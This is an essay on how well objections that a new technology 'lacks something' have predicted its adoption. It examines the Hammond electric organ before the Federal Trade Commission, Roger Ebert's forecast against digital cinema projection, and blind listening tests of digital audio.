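# "Something Is Missing": How Well Quality Objections Have Predicted the Adoption of New Technology

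## What is a quality-gap objection, and when is it right?

When a new technology begins to do the work of an old one, people who know the old one well often object that the new one lacks something. Cinematographers missed the look of film in digital pictures, and record collectors missed warmth in digital sound. Chess masters doubted that a computer could have intuition, and translators doubted that a machine could translate what it did not understand. Most of these criticisms are also forecasts, because the speaker expects the shortcoming to last and to matter enough that people keep using the old technology. The film critic Roger Ebert made a forecast about digital projection in 1999.

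A quality-gap objection is the claim that a new technology (the newcomer) lacks some quality of the established technology or human practice (the incumbent) and will therefore not replace it. Adoption means the share of actual use or sales that the newcomer takes. The objection is most likely to be wrong when it infers low adoption from the missing quality, because how good a newcomer is and how widely people adopt it are separate matters.

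### Four claims in one

Whoever makes the objection usually asserts four things at once:

1. A difference exists now.
2. People perceive the difference even when nobody tells them which is which.
3. The difference will last.
4. The difference will prevent adoption.

Each of these can be true or false on its own. A meter may register a difference that no listener hears. A difference that everybody notices this year may be gone in next year's model. Even an obvious and permanent difference may do little to hold back sales, as with paper plates, which sell very well although nobody mistakes them for porcelain.

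A new product can also fail when nobody can tell it apart from the old one. A flawless copy of a painting sells for a small fraction of the original's price because buyers care who painted it. People who value a thing for who or what made it have a preference for origin. They often describe this preference as a concern about quality, which causes confusion because no improvement to the new product will satisfy them.

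### How to score an objection

A quality-gap objection can be scored roughly by whether the gap closed and what happened in the market. A gap is temporary if the difference in quality later disappears or people can no longer perceive it. A gap is lasting if it remains after decades of development, although this judgment is provisional because the gap could still close. In the market, the newcomer may come to dominate, share the market with the incumbent, or stay marginal. A newcomer that has taken most of the market counts as dominant even if a minority keeps using the incumbent, which is called niche survival.

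| | Newcomer dominant | Shared market | Newcomer marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporary gap** | Wrong about the gap and about adoption | Wrong about the gap, half right about adoption | Right about adoption, for the wrong reason |
| **Lasting gap** | Right about the gap, wrong about adoption | Right about the gap, half right about adoption | Right about both |

Even an objector who correctly predicted that the quality gap would last and that the new technology would fail may have been lucky, because the technology could have failed for another reason, such as its high price or its maker's bankruptcy.

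A claim needs a date, a measure and a market before anyone can score it. "In 1950, fewer than one in ten American churches that buy an organ will buy an electric one" can be scored, but "An electric organ will never sound right" names no market, no measure and no date by which it could be proved wrong. The date matters because a gap that is wide after five years may be gone after thirty. The measure matters because a cheap newcomer can lead in units sold long before it leads in revenue. The market matters because the result may differ between concert halls, parish churches and living rooms. Claims about quality need the same details, so parity here means that the newcomer equals the incumbent on a stated measure.

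A quality-gap objection is harder to assess when it names something hard to define, such as warmth, soul or life. The objector may well be right that the quality can't be put into words, since people can often tell apart things they cannot describe. But a blind test should still help. A listener who hears life in one recording and none in another should be able to tell which is which with the labels removed. If the objector accepts no test, nobody can establish parity, because after each improvement the objector can reply that the essential thing is still absent. Only the claim about adoption can then be scored.

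The usual test is a blind test, where the judges do not know which technology produced what they see, hear or read. Blinding removes the influence of loyalty and expectation, but the tester still chooses the judges, the equipment and the samples. Judges who cannot tell two technologies apart on short, easy samples might be able to on long, difficult ones.

Judging a new objection requires a base rate, which here means how often such objections proved right in a defined set of comparable past cases. A forecaster would start from that frequency and adjust it for the case at hand. An accurate frequency is hard to get because of selection bias, the distortion that arises when people remember or collect cases because of how they turned out. Lists of foolish predictions are full of experts who dismissed something that went on to succeed, but they omit experts who dismissed something that then disappeared,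 because hardly anyone remembers it.

### The Hammond organ before the Federal Trade Commission

In the 1930s organists, a physicist and government lawyers argued under oath about whether the Hammond electric organ lacked what a pipe organ had. A Chicago clock company had put the Hammond on sale in April 1935. Instead of pipes, it has small wheels that spin near magnets to generate electric currents. The player mixes these currents with sliding drawbars, and a loudspeaker turns the result into sound. According to New Music USA's *"Hearing" the Hammond Organ*, a standard installation cost $1,250, far less than all but the most modest pipe organs. The company advertised that the Hammond could play the great works of the organ repertoire "without sacrifice" and that many organists thought it comparable to pipe organs costing as much as $10,000.

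Emerson Richards, a former New Jersey state senator and well-known organ designer, called the sound "hollow, dry, and dead" in a January 1936 trade-journal survey. He had also petitioned the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair competition, to act against the company. Hearings opened in Chicago in March 1937. The fullest contemporary reports are in the organists' monthly, The Diapason. When the case ended, The Diapason (1938) called it a "historic battle over organ tone".

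The easiest thing to establish was that the pipe organ and the Hammond differed. C. P. Boner, a physics professor at the University of Texas, measured the harmonics in the tones of both instruments one at a time and plotted the results in 36 charts. Harmonics are the component tones of a note, at whole-number multiples of its basic frequency, and their relative strengths largely determine its tone colour. A pipe of the thin, string-like kind called a viole d'orchestre had appreciable harmonics up to the thirtieth, while the Hammond's imitation had only nine appreciable harmonics. The fifth harmonic of a pedal trombone pipe reached an amplitude of 40 per cent, against 1 per cent on the Hammond. With a stopped flute, however, Boner found the same number of harmonics on both instruments.

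Hammond's lawyers answered that a meter is no substitute for an ear. According to Ng's dissertation *The Heritage of the Future* (2015), which draws on the Commission's case files, they showed Boner the chart of an unidentified sound, and he could not tell from it whether the sound was musical or desirable. This did not refute his measurements, but it was a fair reply, because the charts could not establish what people hear.

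On the evening of 10 March 1937, nine musicians at the University of Chicago's Rockefeller Memorial Chapel tried to tell a Hammond organ from the chapel's Aeolian-Skinner pipe organ by ear. The pipe organ was worth $75,000 according to New Music USA, or $70,000 according to Ng. The musicians sat halfway down the nave, where they could not see the Hammond's console, and wrote down which instrument they thought was playing in each of thirty short excerpts. The Diapason printed the score of one juror, the choral conductor Edgar Nelson, who got 18 right and 7 wrong and was undecided on 5. By the count of Hammond's lawyers, the jury as a whole was wrong or uncertain 44.5 per cent of the time.

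The lawyers' main argument, which rested on that number, is weaker than it looks. The jurors were right 55.5 per cent of the time, while guessing on every excerpt, with no "undecided" answers, would have scored about 50 per cent. Nelson was right on 18 of the 25 excerpts for which he gave an answer, and a guesser would do that well only about 2 per cent of the time. So the experts could hear some difference, though much less than "hollow, dry, and dead" suggests. Lay listeners in an English class at the university took the same test and, by Ng's account, did not do much better than chance.

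*Complaint against the Hammond Organ Company*, a later compilation by Lester on a Hammond enthusiasts' website, puts the musicians' individual error rates between 10 and 90 per cent. It describes a jury of ten, but The Diapason names nine members, so the range may not be reliable. If it is, one musician got 27 out of 30 answers wrong. Guessing is very unlikely to produce that many errors, so that musician could tell the two instruments apart very well but had attached the wrong names to them.

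Both sides attacked the test. Porter Heaps, who worked for Hammond, played the chapel organ for the thirty excerpts and chose which stops, or sets of pipes, would sound. The Commission's lawyer accused him of disguising the pipe organ. In a Tchaikovsky movement, Ng relates, Heaps had supposedly drowned out the French horn stop with a loud flute, and he had left 63 of the organ's stops unused. The trial examiner asked Richards whether he meant that the pipe organ had imitated the Hammond, and Richards said yes. The Commission agreed. It found that flute tones had predominated even in pieces that called for few or none, and that most excerpts had lasted fifteen seconds or less. Hammond complained that the musicians had relied on "tip-offs" that were not musical: the Hammond's notes started more abruptly, its tuning was too exact, and its sound came from loudspeakers instead of from pipes spread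 around the building.

The Commission had the stronger argument. Flutes were the one family of stops in which Boner had found the instruments alike, so a test dominated by flutes could not show whether listeners would miss the strings and reeds. Hammond's complaint is harder to accept, since an abrupt attack is part of how an instrument sounds to someone in a pew. The jurors' testimony is probably more informative than their scores. They did hear a gap, but mainly in loud playing. Nelson could hear no difference at moderate volume and below, apart from a lack of depth in the pedals. Arthur Dunham, a church organist, found some of the soft combinations "very charming" but lost interest when the playing grew louder. The conductor Ebba Sundstrom easily told the two instruments apart at full volume.

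There was less discussion of whether the gap would last. Richards was sure that it would, but he gave no date and no way to measure it. Asked whether anything could bring life into the corpse, he replied that one can make a corpse at a wake appear merry but cannot revive it. The hearing did not supply a measure either, and The Diapason described most of another day as a "fruitless effort to try to describe differences in tone in words". Boner reckoned that the Hammond would need 30 or 40 drawbars to match the pipes, and that only an octopus could play it. His objection was more useful because engineers can count missing harmonics and try to supply them.

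The Commission's lawyer was more careful than either, saying he was "not wise enough to predict" what electronic tone might become. The order of July 1938 therefore covered only the instrument "as now constructed". Within that limit, the experts won on nearly every point. The Commission forbade the company to claim that the Hammond could produce the full range of tone colour that the classical repertoire requires, that its harmonics equalled those of a pipe organ, or that it was comparable to an ordinary $10,000 pipe organ. The commissioners had declined an invitation to hear the instrument, saying they were not musical critics.

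None of this determined what churches bought. By May 1937, according to an exhibit that Ng reproduces, 1,131 churches had bought a Hammond, out of about 2,700 instruments sold. Richards had testified that the company could make no more than a quarter of its sales if buyers did not believe the Hammond equaled a pipe organ. The order was a rough test of that forecast, and the forecast failed, because Hammonds kept selling briskly until the Second World War, according to New Music USA. Laurens Hammond, the inventor, told The Diapason that publicity from the case had brought in enough extra sales to cover the cost of the case.

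Hammond's lawyers forecast no better. They had predicted that "within a very few short years" making pipe organs would be about as lively a business as making kerosene lamps. The pipe-organ trade had already collapsed before the Hammond appeared, when talking pictures ended demand for theatre organs. It reached its low point in 1935, and by the end of the decade both its sales and the number of its firms were rising. New Music USA finds no surviving evidence that the Hammond made a measurable difference to pipe-organ sales. The Hammond probably did take some sales, since Wicks, a pipe-organ builder, claimed to have lost $200,000 of business to it, and Hammond conceded that some of his customers could have afforded a cheap pipe organ. The trade might also have recovered faster without a new competitor.

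The experts misjudged adoption mainly because they compared the Hammond with pipe organs instead of with its buyers' actual alternatives. Congregations that bought a Hammond tended to be smaller, poorer and more rural than those with pipe organs, and many had not been looking for an organ before the Hammond appeared. Their alternative was something like a harmonium, the small reed organ used in parlours and chapels, or no organ. William Barnes, who testified for the government, had called the Hammond "an improvement on the harmonium" in 1935. One of the nine jurors, Horace Whitehouse, a professor of organ, played a Hammond every Sunday for a church school.

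In American churches up to the war, the case counts as a lasting gap and a shared market. The objectors were right about how the Hammond sounded but at best half right about its prospects. This classification depends, however, on how one defines the newcomer and the market. If the newcomer is the electronic organ in general, the gap looks more temporary. Ng judges that a modern instrument playing recorded samples of real pipes would meet the Commission's 1938 standard, though many organists still scorn such instruments. If the market is every place where people play an organ, the Hammond dominated. The company sold more than two million instruments in its first fifty years, many of them to jazz and rock players, who liked the abrupt attack that had made the instrument recognizable in the chapel. When the company removed the click at the start of each note, customers made it put the click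 back.

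## Why did digital projection replace film?

For about a century, cinemas showed movies by running a strip of film, usually 35mm wide, past a bright lamp. Most switched between 2009 and 2014 to digital projectors, which make the picture from a computer file. Roger Ebert's forecast was about projectors. Filmmakers also switched to digital cameras, but shooting and projecting are separate choices. A studio can scan a movie shot on film and show it digitally, and before the cinemas converted, studios printed digitally shot movies onto film.

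### Ebert's case against digital projection

In December 1999, Ebert wrote in the Chicago Sun-Times, "I have seen the future of the cinema, and it is not digital." He predicted that future cinemas would use film and would not receive movies by satellite, but gave no date. Earlier that year, *The Phantom Menace*, a *Star Wars* movie, had played on digital projectors in four auditoriums. Ebert had seen digital projection demonstrated at Cannes, but relied on other viewers' accounts of the *Star Wars* showings. Their ratings of the better system, made by Texas Instruments, ranged from 85 per cent as good as film to about equal to it, so by Ebert's own account the gap in picture quality was already small.

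Most of Ebert's article dealt with things that anyone could check. The Texas Instruments chip had 1280 by 1024 pixels, while high-definition television sets already on sale had 1920 by 1080, so people might get a better picture at home. A movie compressed 4-to-1 still filled twenty hard drives, which a truck had to bring to each cinema. Satellite delivery would need 40-to-1 compression, which nobody had shown in public. A projector cost $110,000 to $150,000, and the drives another $75,000. Pirates might get a perfect copy by breaking the encryption or bribing a projectionist. Ebert also asked why cinema owners would spend so much when the savings on film prints would go to the studios.

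He also worried, more vaguely, that digital audiences might find they were missing "an ineffable part of the moviegoing experience". Some theorists believed that film produces reverie and video produces hypnosis, and Hollywood had not paid for any research on the question.

Ebert backed a rival system called MaxiVision48, a film projector invented by the Hollywood film editor Dean Goodhill. It held the film steadier and could show 48 frames a second instead of the usual 24. At 48 frames it used only 50 per cent more film, presumably because each frame took up three-quarters of the usual length. It cost a cinema about $10,000. Goodhill said the picture was "500 percent better" than either ordinary film or the Texas Instruments system. Ebert wrote "Case closed" after a demonstration in a workshop in San Luis Obispo, California, where he watched a test scene of a man walking past a picket fence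 and watering a lawn while a truck drives by. At 24 frames a second the fence would flutter and the drops would blur, but Ebert could see every picket and read the side of the truck.

The demonstration did not settle the matter, because it compared frame rates. A picket fence also flutters on a digital projector at 24 frames a second, and digital projectors can run faster too. Movies at 48 frames a second later reached cinemas on digital projectors but did not catch on. Ebert had also seen the two systems on separate occasions, with different material on each.

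### The engineers' ten-year forecast

The Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers, which helps to set the industry's technical standards, made a more careful forecast. Its Hollywood section held a seminar in May 2001 on the premise that it was "neither possible nor desirable that film will disappear in the next 10 years". Rayton (2001), in *To DLP or Not to DLP. That is the Question!*, described the demonstrations for a newsletter devoted to 70mm film. The only direct comparison was a trailer for *Pearl Harbor*, shown once on film and once with a Texas Instruments digital projector. Rayton found the digital version bright and sharp, but thought the actors' skin looked as if it were covered in a thin layer of cement dust. The test was not blind, and Rayton admitted to a bias towards film. If anything, though, the test probably favoured digital, since a film trailer is several copies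 removed from the original negative.

Rayton also forecast adoption more accurately than Ebert did. He wrote that the wish to save money on prints "will almost certainly overwhelm most other considerations", whatever the picture looked like. He expected film prints to remain available for a long time, mainly for museums, film clubs and other later showings.

Doubt about digital cinema was reasonable, because its enthusiasts had been wrong for fifty years. *The Many False Starts of the Digital Cinema Revolution* (Kirsner, 2008) traces the idea to the producer Samuel Goldwyn, who in 1949 expected studios to send movies to thousands of theatres electronically. In 1954 a television engineer, Albert Abramson, described how it would work by 1968. In the summer of 1999 the trade paper Variety published a scenario in which the head of a cinema chain downloads the weekend's movies by satellite in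 August 2004.

### How the cinemas converted

The early projectors came in competing formats, and no cinema wanted to buy the wrong one. The six largest Hollywood studios therefore formed a joint company, Digital Cinema Initiatives, in March 2002 to write a common specification. *Pandora's Digital Box* (Bordwell, 2012) gives the fullest account of its work. The specification, published in July 2005, required a picture about 2,000 pixels wide (2K) and allowed one twice as wide (4K). It also required finer gradations of colour than the early projectors offered. Each movie would come as an encrypted file that only a particular server and projector could open. By then Texas Instruments had a 2K chip, which three manufacturers built into projectors, and Sony had its own system.

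Paying for the equipment took longer. A digital projector that met the standard cost $70,000 to $100,000, while a film projector cost $20,000 to $50,000 and would run for many years. The cinema would pay for the projector, but the distributor, usually a studio, would save the cost of making and shipping prints. Ebert had pointed out this conflict of interest.

The solution was the virtual print fee, which passed some of the distributor's savings on to the cinema. A go-between company lent the cinema a projector, and each time the cinema booked a movie, the distributor paid that company a fee instead of buying a print. The fee was about $1,000 in 2005 and later about $800. The cinema paid the rest and eventually owned the projector. At $800 a booking, the fees would cover a $70,000 projector after 88 bookings. A screen that changed movies every two weeks would reach that number in less than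 three and a half years. This estimate leaves out interest, the server and maintenance.

In October 2008 the studios offered the three largest US chains about $1 billion in such help, but the financial crisis held up the loans. The bank JP Morgan was not close to completing $660 million of financing for 14,000 screens until early 2010, according to Digital TV News' *Digital Cinema building momentum as 3D drives market* (2010). Most of the fee agreements were due to expire at the end of 2012, so a cinema that waited risked losing the subsidy.

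3-D gave cinemas a reason to want digital projectors, because the new 3-D releases required them and cinemas could charge $2 to $5 more for a ticket. The directors George Lucas and James Cameron had made this pitch to theatre owners in 2005, and Cameron's *Avatar*, released in December 2009, bore it out. More than 80 per cent of its takings in the first 47 days came from 3-D showings. *Pandora's digital box* (Bordwell, 2011), a blog post that later grew into a book, calls 3-D "the Trojan Horse for digital projection", since cinemas kept the projectors after the excitement about 3-D had faded. The number of digital screens more than doubled in the year after *Avatar*. It is hard to tell how much of that increase the movie caused, because the chains' financing came through at about the same time.

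The studios then began to withdraw film prints because supplying both formats cost more than supplying either one alone. In March 2011 the head of the US theatre owners' association warned members that prints could be unavailable by the end of 2013, and Twentieth Century Fox announced that it would stop circulating them at the end of 2012. After that, cinema owners who preferred the look of film could keep using it only if they gave up new Hollywood movies.

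The table gives the number and share of the world's cinema screens that were digital. The figures for 2008 and 2009 are based on MarketingProfs' *3d driving digital cinema growth*. The counts for 2011 and 2012 come from *Digital Projection Domination Grows, with 90 Percent Penetration of Cinema Screens* (2013), by the research firm IHS. The later counts come from *Theatrical Market Statistics 2014* (2015) and *2016 Theatrical Market Statistics Report* (2017), both by the MPAA, the studios' trade association. Bordwell gives the rest. Shares marked "about" are calculated from these counts and could be off by several percentage points, because the sources disagree on the total number of screens.

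| End of year | Digital screens | Share of all screens |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 30 | under 0.1% |
| 2002 (July) | 116 | about 0.1% |
| 2005 | 848 | under 1% |
| 2008 | about 8,800 | about 8% |
| 2009 | 16,405 | 15% |
| 2010 | 36,103 | about 29% |
| 2011 | 63,825 | about 47% |
| 2012 | 89,341 | about 65% |
| 2013 | 111,329 | 83% |
| 2014 | 127,466 | 90% |
| 2015 | 141,050 | 93% |
| 2016 | 155,069 | 95% |

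The last stage of the switch to digital went faster than analysts expected. In 2011 IHS expected digital to reach 77 per cent of screens by 2014, according to Advanced Television's *Celluloid cinema dying fast*, but the actual figure was 90 per cent. In the United States and Canada, only 872 of more than 43,000 screens were still film-only in 2016.

### How the forecasts did

Ebert's main forecast was wrong, though for a long time it looked right. At the end of 2009, ten years after the article, about 85 per cent of the world's screens still used film. Three years later, roughly a third did.

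The engineers' premise that film would not disappear within ten years came true. The ten years ended in May 2011, and in June there were 46,000 digital screens, according to *Digital Cinema Experiences Strong Growth* (2011) in the society's own journal. That was a little over a third of the total. Digital passed film about seven months later, so a forecast that film would stay dominant for twelve years would have failed. The engineers' premise required only that film survive, and it still has not disappeared.

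Ebert's objections about the equipment need separate scores:

- He was right about the resolution of the 1999 chip, and the new standard fixed it, but only just. A 2K picture in the common widescreen shape has 1998 by 1080 pixels, which is 4 per cent more than high-definition television. If pixels were all that mattered, the cinema would have had almost no advantage over a good television set.
- Compression of 40 to 1 proved unnecessary. An hour of a movie at the standard's maximum rate takes up about 115 gigabytes, by Bordwell's figure, which works out at about 7 to 1 for a 2K picture. Distributors gave up on satellites for the time being and sent hard drives by courier. Ebert had assumed that digital cinema depended on its most difficult method of delivery.
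- Digital projectors did cost far more than film projectors, and they still did when cinemas bought them. The price fell by perhaps a third, but the fee mattered more, because it changed who paid.
- Piracy worked in the opposite direction from the one Ebert expected. Pirates were already copying film prints and recording movies off the screen. The studios wanted digital projection partly because they could encrypt the files and hide a watermark in the picture that would identify the cinema where a copy was made. Arguments over security did help to delay the standard.

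Skin tones improved for a similar reason to resolution. Engineers had a measurable shortfall to correct, as with the Hammond's missing harmonics. Rayton reported that engineers at the seminar readily admitted the projectors' 10-bit colour would have to become at least 12-bit, and the 2005 standard specified 12-bit.

MaxiVision48 never became a commercial format. Bordwell mentions Goodhill among the inventors who found how hard it is to move the industry from 24 frames a second. The cost of prints was probably a more basic problem. The system was cheap for cinemas, but it was the studios that were pressing for change, and they wanted to stop paying for prints. At 48 frames a second, each print would have used 50% more film. Ebert knew that the studios hoped to save on prints, but his cost comparison covered only the projectors.

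Nobody seems to have tested whether audiences missed some quality of film that is hard to describe. Bordwell, a historian, thought that most moviegoers would not have known they were no longer watching film and that few would have cared, but this was his impression, not a survey finding. As a crude check, ticket sales in the United States and Canada were 1.34 billion in 2008, when few screens were digital, and 1.32 billion in 2016, when almost all were. Tickets per person fell from 4.2 to 3.8, so a small loss of appeal is possible, though there are more obvious explanations, such as the growth of online streaming. If film did create reverie, losing it did not stop many people from going to the movies.

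Ebert withdrew his forecast in November 2011, before digital had reached half of the world's screens. "My war is over, my side lost," he wrote. He had preferred film until late in the process, and like many critics he had insisted that he always knew when he was not watching a film print, but he admitted that "the day came when I didn't." He also wondered why he had assumed that the studios would use satellites.

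Ebert's admission is good evidence that the quality gap had closed for ordinary showings. He was a trained viewer with every reason to notice a difference, and he made the mistake during normal viewing, so it was something like an accidental blind test. But it is one person's recollection, with no count of right and wrong guesses, and it concerns new releases compared with 35mm prints. He still found restored prints on 70mm film, which is twice as wide, "breathtaking", and MaxiVision was still his favourite format. In the terms used for the Hammond organ, the gap between digital and 35mm was temporary and digital became dominant, so Ebert was wrong about both.

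The comparison with a perfect 35mm print was also a little unfair to digital. Prints picked up dust and scratches every time they ran, so most ticket buyers saw film in worse condition than a critic at a press screening did. In India, many local observers thought even low-resolution digital projection was better than the worn prints and dim lamps of village screenings.

### What is left of film

Digital also replaced film in cameras, though less completely. By 2014 directors were shooting most Hollywood movies digitally, according to Nautilus' *Are Digital Cameras Changing the Nature of Movies?* (2014). A group of prominent directors kept using film and worked to keep it on sale. The director Christopher Nolan urged others in the industry to support Kodak so that it could keep making motion-picture film, according to emails reported in Combs's *How Christopher Nolan and Breaking Bad producer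 helped to save Kodak film* (2026). The lobbying led to long-term purchase agreements with five major studios, according to the Chinese essayist 万有逻辑 in *《奥德赛》的41块银幕* ("The 41 screens of *The Odyssey*", 2026). Film therefore survived partly because the studios promised to buy it when ordinary demand might not have kept the production line open. The business now looks healthier, and in April 2026 Kodak announced a new colour negative film for movies, VERITA 200D.

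Nolan's *The Odyssey*, released in July 2026, is the best recent evidence for the appeal of film. It is the first feature shot entirely with IMAX film cameras, and the production used more than 2.1 million feet of 70mm film. Only 41 cinemas in the world could project the movie in IMAX 70mm, according to Gulf News' *'The Odyssey' sparks IMAX stampede — and a backlash* (2026). That was 11 more than for Nolan's *Oppenheimer* in 2023, according to Dunn's *Where Can You Watch Films in IMAX 70mm?* (2026). Those 41 screens are a small fraction of IMAX's total, but they brought in 12.1 per cent of the movie's IMAX takings, according to the Chinese essayist. Demand was strong enough that 39 cinemas extended their film showings to the end of September, SuperHeroHype's *The Odyssey* (2026) reported.

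Film survives here only in a very small niche, with one such screen for roughly every 3,800 digital screens counted in 2016, though specialist cinemas elsewhere still run 35mm and other 70mm prints. The number is unlikely to grow much. Asked about doubling it, IMAX's chief executive, Rich Gelfond, said that "the economics are very difficult to meet" (Chitwood, 2026, *Why Imax Isn't Building a Bunch of New 70mm Projectors*). The projector costs $50,000, less than many cinemas paid for their first digital one. But the cinema also needs a very large projection booth, a forklift and film prints, and a single print of *The Odyssey* weighs 270 kilograms.

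The demand for 70mm shows that some viewers will pay and travel for a showing on film. It does not show that they can see the difference between film and digital projection, because the 70mm showings also differed from ordinary ones in other ways. The screens were huge, and IMAX confirmed that its screens showed substantially more of the image than standard cinemas, which cropped it. The showings were also scarce, and Nolan had promoted the format. A fair blind test would put the same framing on the same screen from a film print and from a digital file.

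Some of film's appeal may come from how the picture was made. The Chinese essayist argues that when software can generate any picture, audiences will pay extra for something that a crew really filmed. That may be true, but it is a reason to value shooting on film rather than projecting it. Most people who saw *The Odyssey* saw it through a digital projector, so any qualities the film camera gave the picture, such as grain or colour, reached them in a computer file.

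Ebert's admiration for large film formats is probably the part of his article that has aged best. In 1999 he called IMAX and 70mm very good but set them aside because they needed wide film, unwieldy prints and special projectors. He wanted film to survive as the cheap, ordinary way to show a movie, in the projectors that cinemas already owned, but it has survived mainly as an expensive special event.

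## Could listeners hear what digital sound was said to lack?

Digital sound reached homes a generation before digital projectors became standard in cinemas. Many record collectors objected to it much as Ebert objected to digital pictures, calling it cold, harsh or lifeless. Researchers ran blind tests of digital sound, however, so there is less need to rely on what one critic remembered noticing.

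### What a compact disc keeps

A microphone turns sound into a voltage that rises and falls with the air pressure. An analogue recording keeps a continuous copy of that voltage, for instance in the wavy groove of a vinyl LP. A digital recorder measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores the measurements, called samples, as numbers. A compact disc (CD) holds 44,100 samples a second for each of its two stereo channels. Each sample is 16 binary digits, or bits, long (its word length), so it can take any of 65,536 values.

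According to the sampling theorem, a digital recording's samples determine the whole sound wave exactly, including the parts between samples, provided that the wave contains no frequency as high as half the sampling rate. For a CD, that limit is 22,050 cycles a second, or 22.05 kHz. Young people with good hearing can hear up to about 20 kHz, and the upper limit is lower for most older adults.

Word length, the number of bits in each sample, affects how well a recording captures quiet sounds. Rounding each sample to the nearest available value adds a small error, which a well-designed recorder turns into a faint, steady hiss. Each extra bit lowers the hiss by about 6 decibels (dB). With 16 bits, the loudest sound on a CD can be about 96 dB above the hiss, compared with perhaps 70 dB on a good LP.

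In theory, a CD leaves out only frequencies too high for people to hear and sounds fainter than its own hiss. If violins sound harsh on a CD, the cause would have to be something else, such as a poor converter or a badly made disc.

### The objections of the 1980s

CDs went on sale in Japan in late 1982 and in the United States the following spring, with the promise of "perfect sound, forever". Doug Sax, one of the fiercest American critics, ran an admired audiophile record label, Sheffield, and a studio that cut master discs for LPs. He gave away "Stop Digital Madness" T-shirts. In a 1982 letter, which Stereophile printed as *The Flip Side of Digital*, Sax called digital recording "a complete failure" and described playbacks at which some listeners were thrilled while others were "literally diving for the exit".

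The next year, when CDs had been in American shops for about two months, Sax wrote that they sounded mediocre and tiring. At $17.98 a disc, he wrote in *Doug Sax on CD*, they offered "half the sound for twice the price". He expected word of mouth to decide their sales, and the word was that they were a big disappointment. But he conceded that the CD's other advantages were so obvious that it needed only very good sound to succeed.

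Archibald pointed out in his editor's introduction, *Larry Archibald on CD*, that Sax was making two separate complaints. Sax said that digital recording was musically unacceptable and that the CD was a poor copy of the digital master tape. The industry's defenders overclaimed too. Peter Burkowitz of the record company PolyGram replied that 16-bit digital recording could not add or subtract "audible sensations of any kind".

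There is decent evidence for the complaint about the discs:

- Sax later told Stereophile that CDs were delivering "maybe 14 bits" of the promised 16. By the 6 dB rule, that would still leave them quieter than an LP.
- Record companies often made CDs from processed copies of the original tape. In the same interview, Sax told Harley that one of Sheffield's own CDs, transferred directly from the original, sounded "quite excellent", though not as good as the analogue master.
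- Some early CDs apparently came from tapes prepared for cutting LPs, with extra treble to make up for what an LP loses, according to the audio engineer Winer. On a CD, that treble would sound harsh.
- Mastering engineers complained to Sony that its digital editor changed the sound, especially when they used it to adjust the volume, Stereophile reported. Sony's designers insisted that this was impossible. But a volume change means recalculating and rounding every sample, so the engineers' complaint was at least plausible.

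Engineers could correct these faults. The mastering engineer Bob Ludwig told Stereophile that CD mastering "really improved" once studios routinely worked with 24 bits and cut down to 16 near the end. Even early digital recordings varied a good deal. A reviewer for Audio (1992) recalled one with lovely strings and no "trace of edginess", and another that was strident. Digital recording alone therefore cannot explain the stridency.

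Other critics went further and blamed digital conversion itself. A reader told Stereophile in October 1983 that the process made music ugly, whatever the recording. Neil Young compared digital sound to "sensory deprivation" in Sinclair's *Neil Young* (1993). This claim is easy to test by playing people the same music with and without conversion to digital and back, and checking whether they hear a difference.

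### The Tiefenbrun test

Ivor Tiefenbrun, the founder of the Scottish turntable maker Linn, agreed to take such a test on 23 February 1984. Linn had helped to publish an attack on a Sony digital processor, the PCM-F1. Stanley Lipshitz of the University of Waterloo had made nearly a hundred recordings with it and thought they sounded superb. He described the test in *The Digital Challenge* (1984), a report for the Boston Audio Society's newsletter. The test took place in Toronto at the home of Linn's local distributor, who used his own Linn and Naim equipment and chose the records.

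Tiefenbrun listened using a switchbox with three settings. At A, the music passed through the Sony processor, which turned it into 16-bit samples and immediately back into an analog signal. At B, the music bypassed the processor. For X, the box picked A or B at random, and nobody in the room knew which. Tiefenbrun could switch among the three for as long as he liked before saying whether X was A or B. Lipshitz had matched the loudness of the two paths to within 0.05 dB, because people tend to prefer the slightly louder of two sounds.

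Tiefenbrun was right 11 times out of 20. This rules out the kind of difference Linn had described, since a listener who was right 90 per cent of the time would score 11 or less in fewer than one test in ten thousand. But 20 trials are too few to rule out a subtle difference. A listener who was right 70 per cent of the time would fail to reach 15 out of 20, the usual standard for statistical significance, in more than half of such tests.

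Later that day, Lipshitz found that he could identify the processor with no music playing, from a slight hiss. The signal going into it was so weak that it was effectively working with about 13 bits. His colleague then mentioned that the switchbox also clicked slightly differently at A and B. They moved the processor to a point where its hiss was inaudible and ran 23 more trials, then discovered that a switch in the wrong position had left it out of the circuit. The sound from the loudspeakers had therefore never changed during those trials, in which Tiefenbrun was wrong 16 times. After they corrected the switch, he was right in only 10 of 37 trials.

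Someone guessing would score 10 or fewer out of 37 only about once in 260 tests. One explanation is that Tiefenbrun could hear the processor but had the labels the wrong way round, like the musician in the Hammond test. Lipshitz thought it more likely that Tiefenbrun was half-consciously listening to the clicks and had remembered them backwards. The void run supports Lipshitz's explanation, because Tiefenbrun made the same kind of error when the clicks were the only difference.

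All the music that day came from LPs, so if LPs have a warmth that CDs lack, the processor evidently did not remove enough of it for Tiefenbrun to notice.

### Tests of high-resolution sound

Around 2000, record companies introduced two formats with higher resolution than the CD, Super Audio CD and DVD-Audio. Audiophile magazines said the improvement was obvious. Meyer and Moran tested this claim in *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop…* (2007), working for about a year with members of the Boston Audio Society, recording engineers and students. Listeners compared a high-resolution disc with the same signal after it passed through a CD recorder, which reduced it to CD quality. The tests used four playback systems, including a mastering studio's and an expensive private one.

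Listeners were right in 276 of 554 trials, or 49.8 per cent. If their true average had been 55 per cent, a total that low would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The best individual score was 8 out of 10. Audiophiles and recording engineers got 52.7 per cent, which is within the range expected from guessing. Everyone else got 30 out of 87, which is strangely low, though one odd subgroup is not very surprising when researchers divide the data in many ways.

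Listeners could hear the CD stage's hiss when the volume was high enough and the music was silent or nearly silent. With the volume 10 dB above the normal setting, one of the researchers detected it 15 times out of 15 in the quiet opening of an unusually quiet recording. Meyer and Moran calculated that the loudest part of the disc would have reached 111 dB at that setting, which is loud enough to damage hearing.

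They also noticed that nearly all the high-resolution discs sounded better than most CDs, even when the signal passed through the CD stage. They attributed this to engineers making the discs for careful listeners, and so not having to squeeze the music into a narrow range of loudness. The audiophiles who praised the new discs therefore probably did hear better sound, but mistakenly credited the format instead of the engineering.

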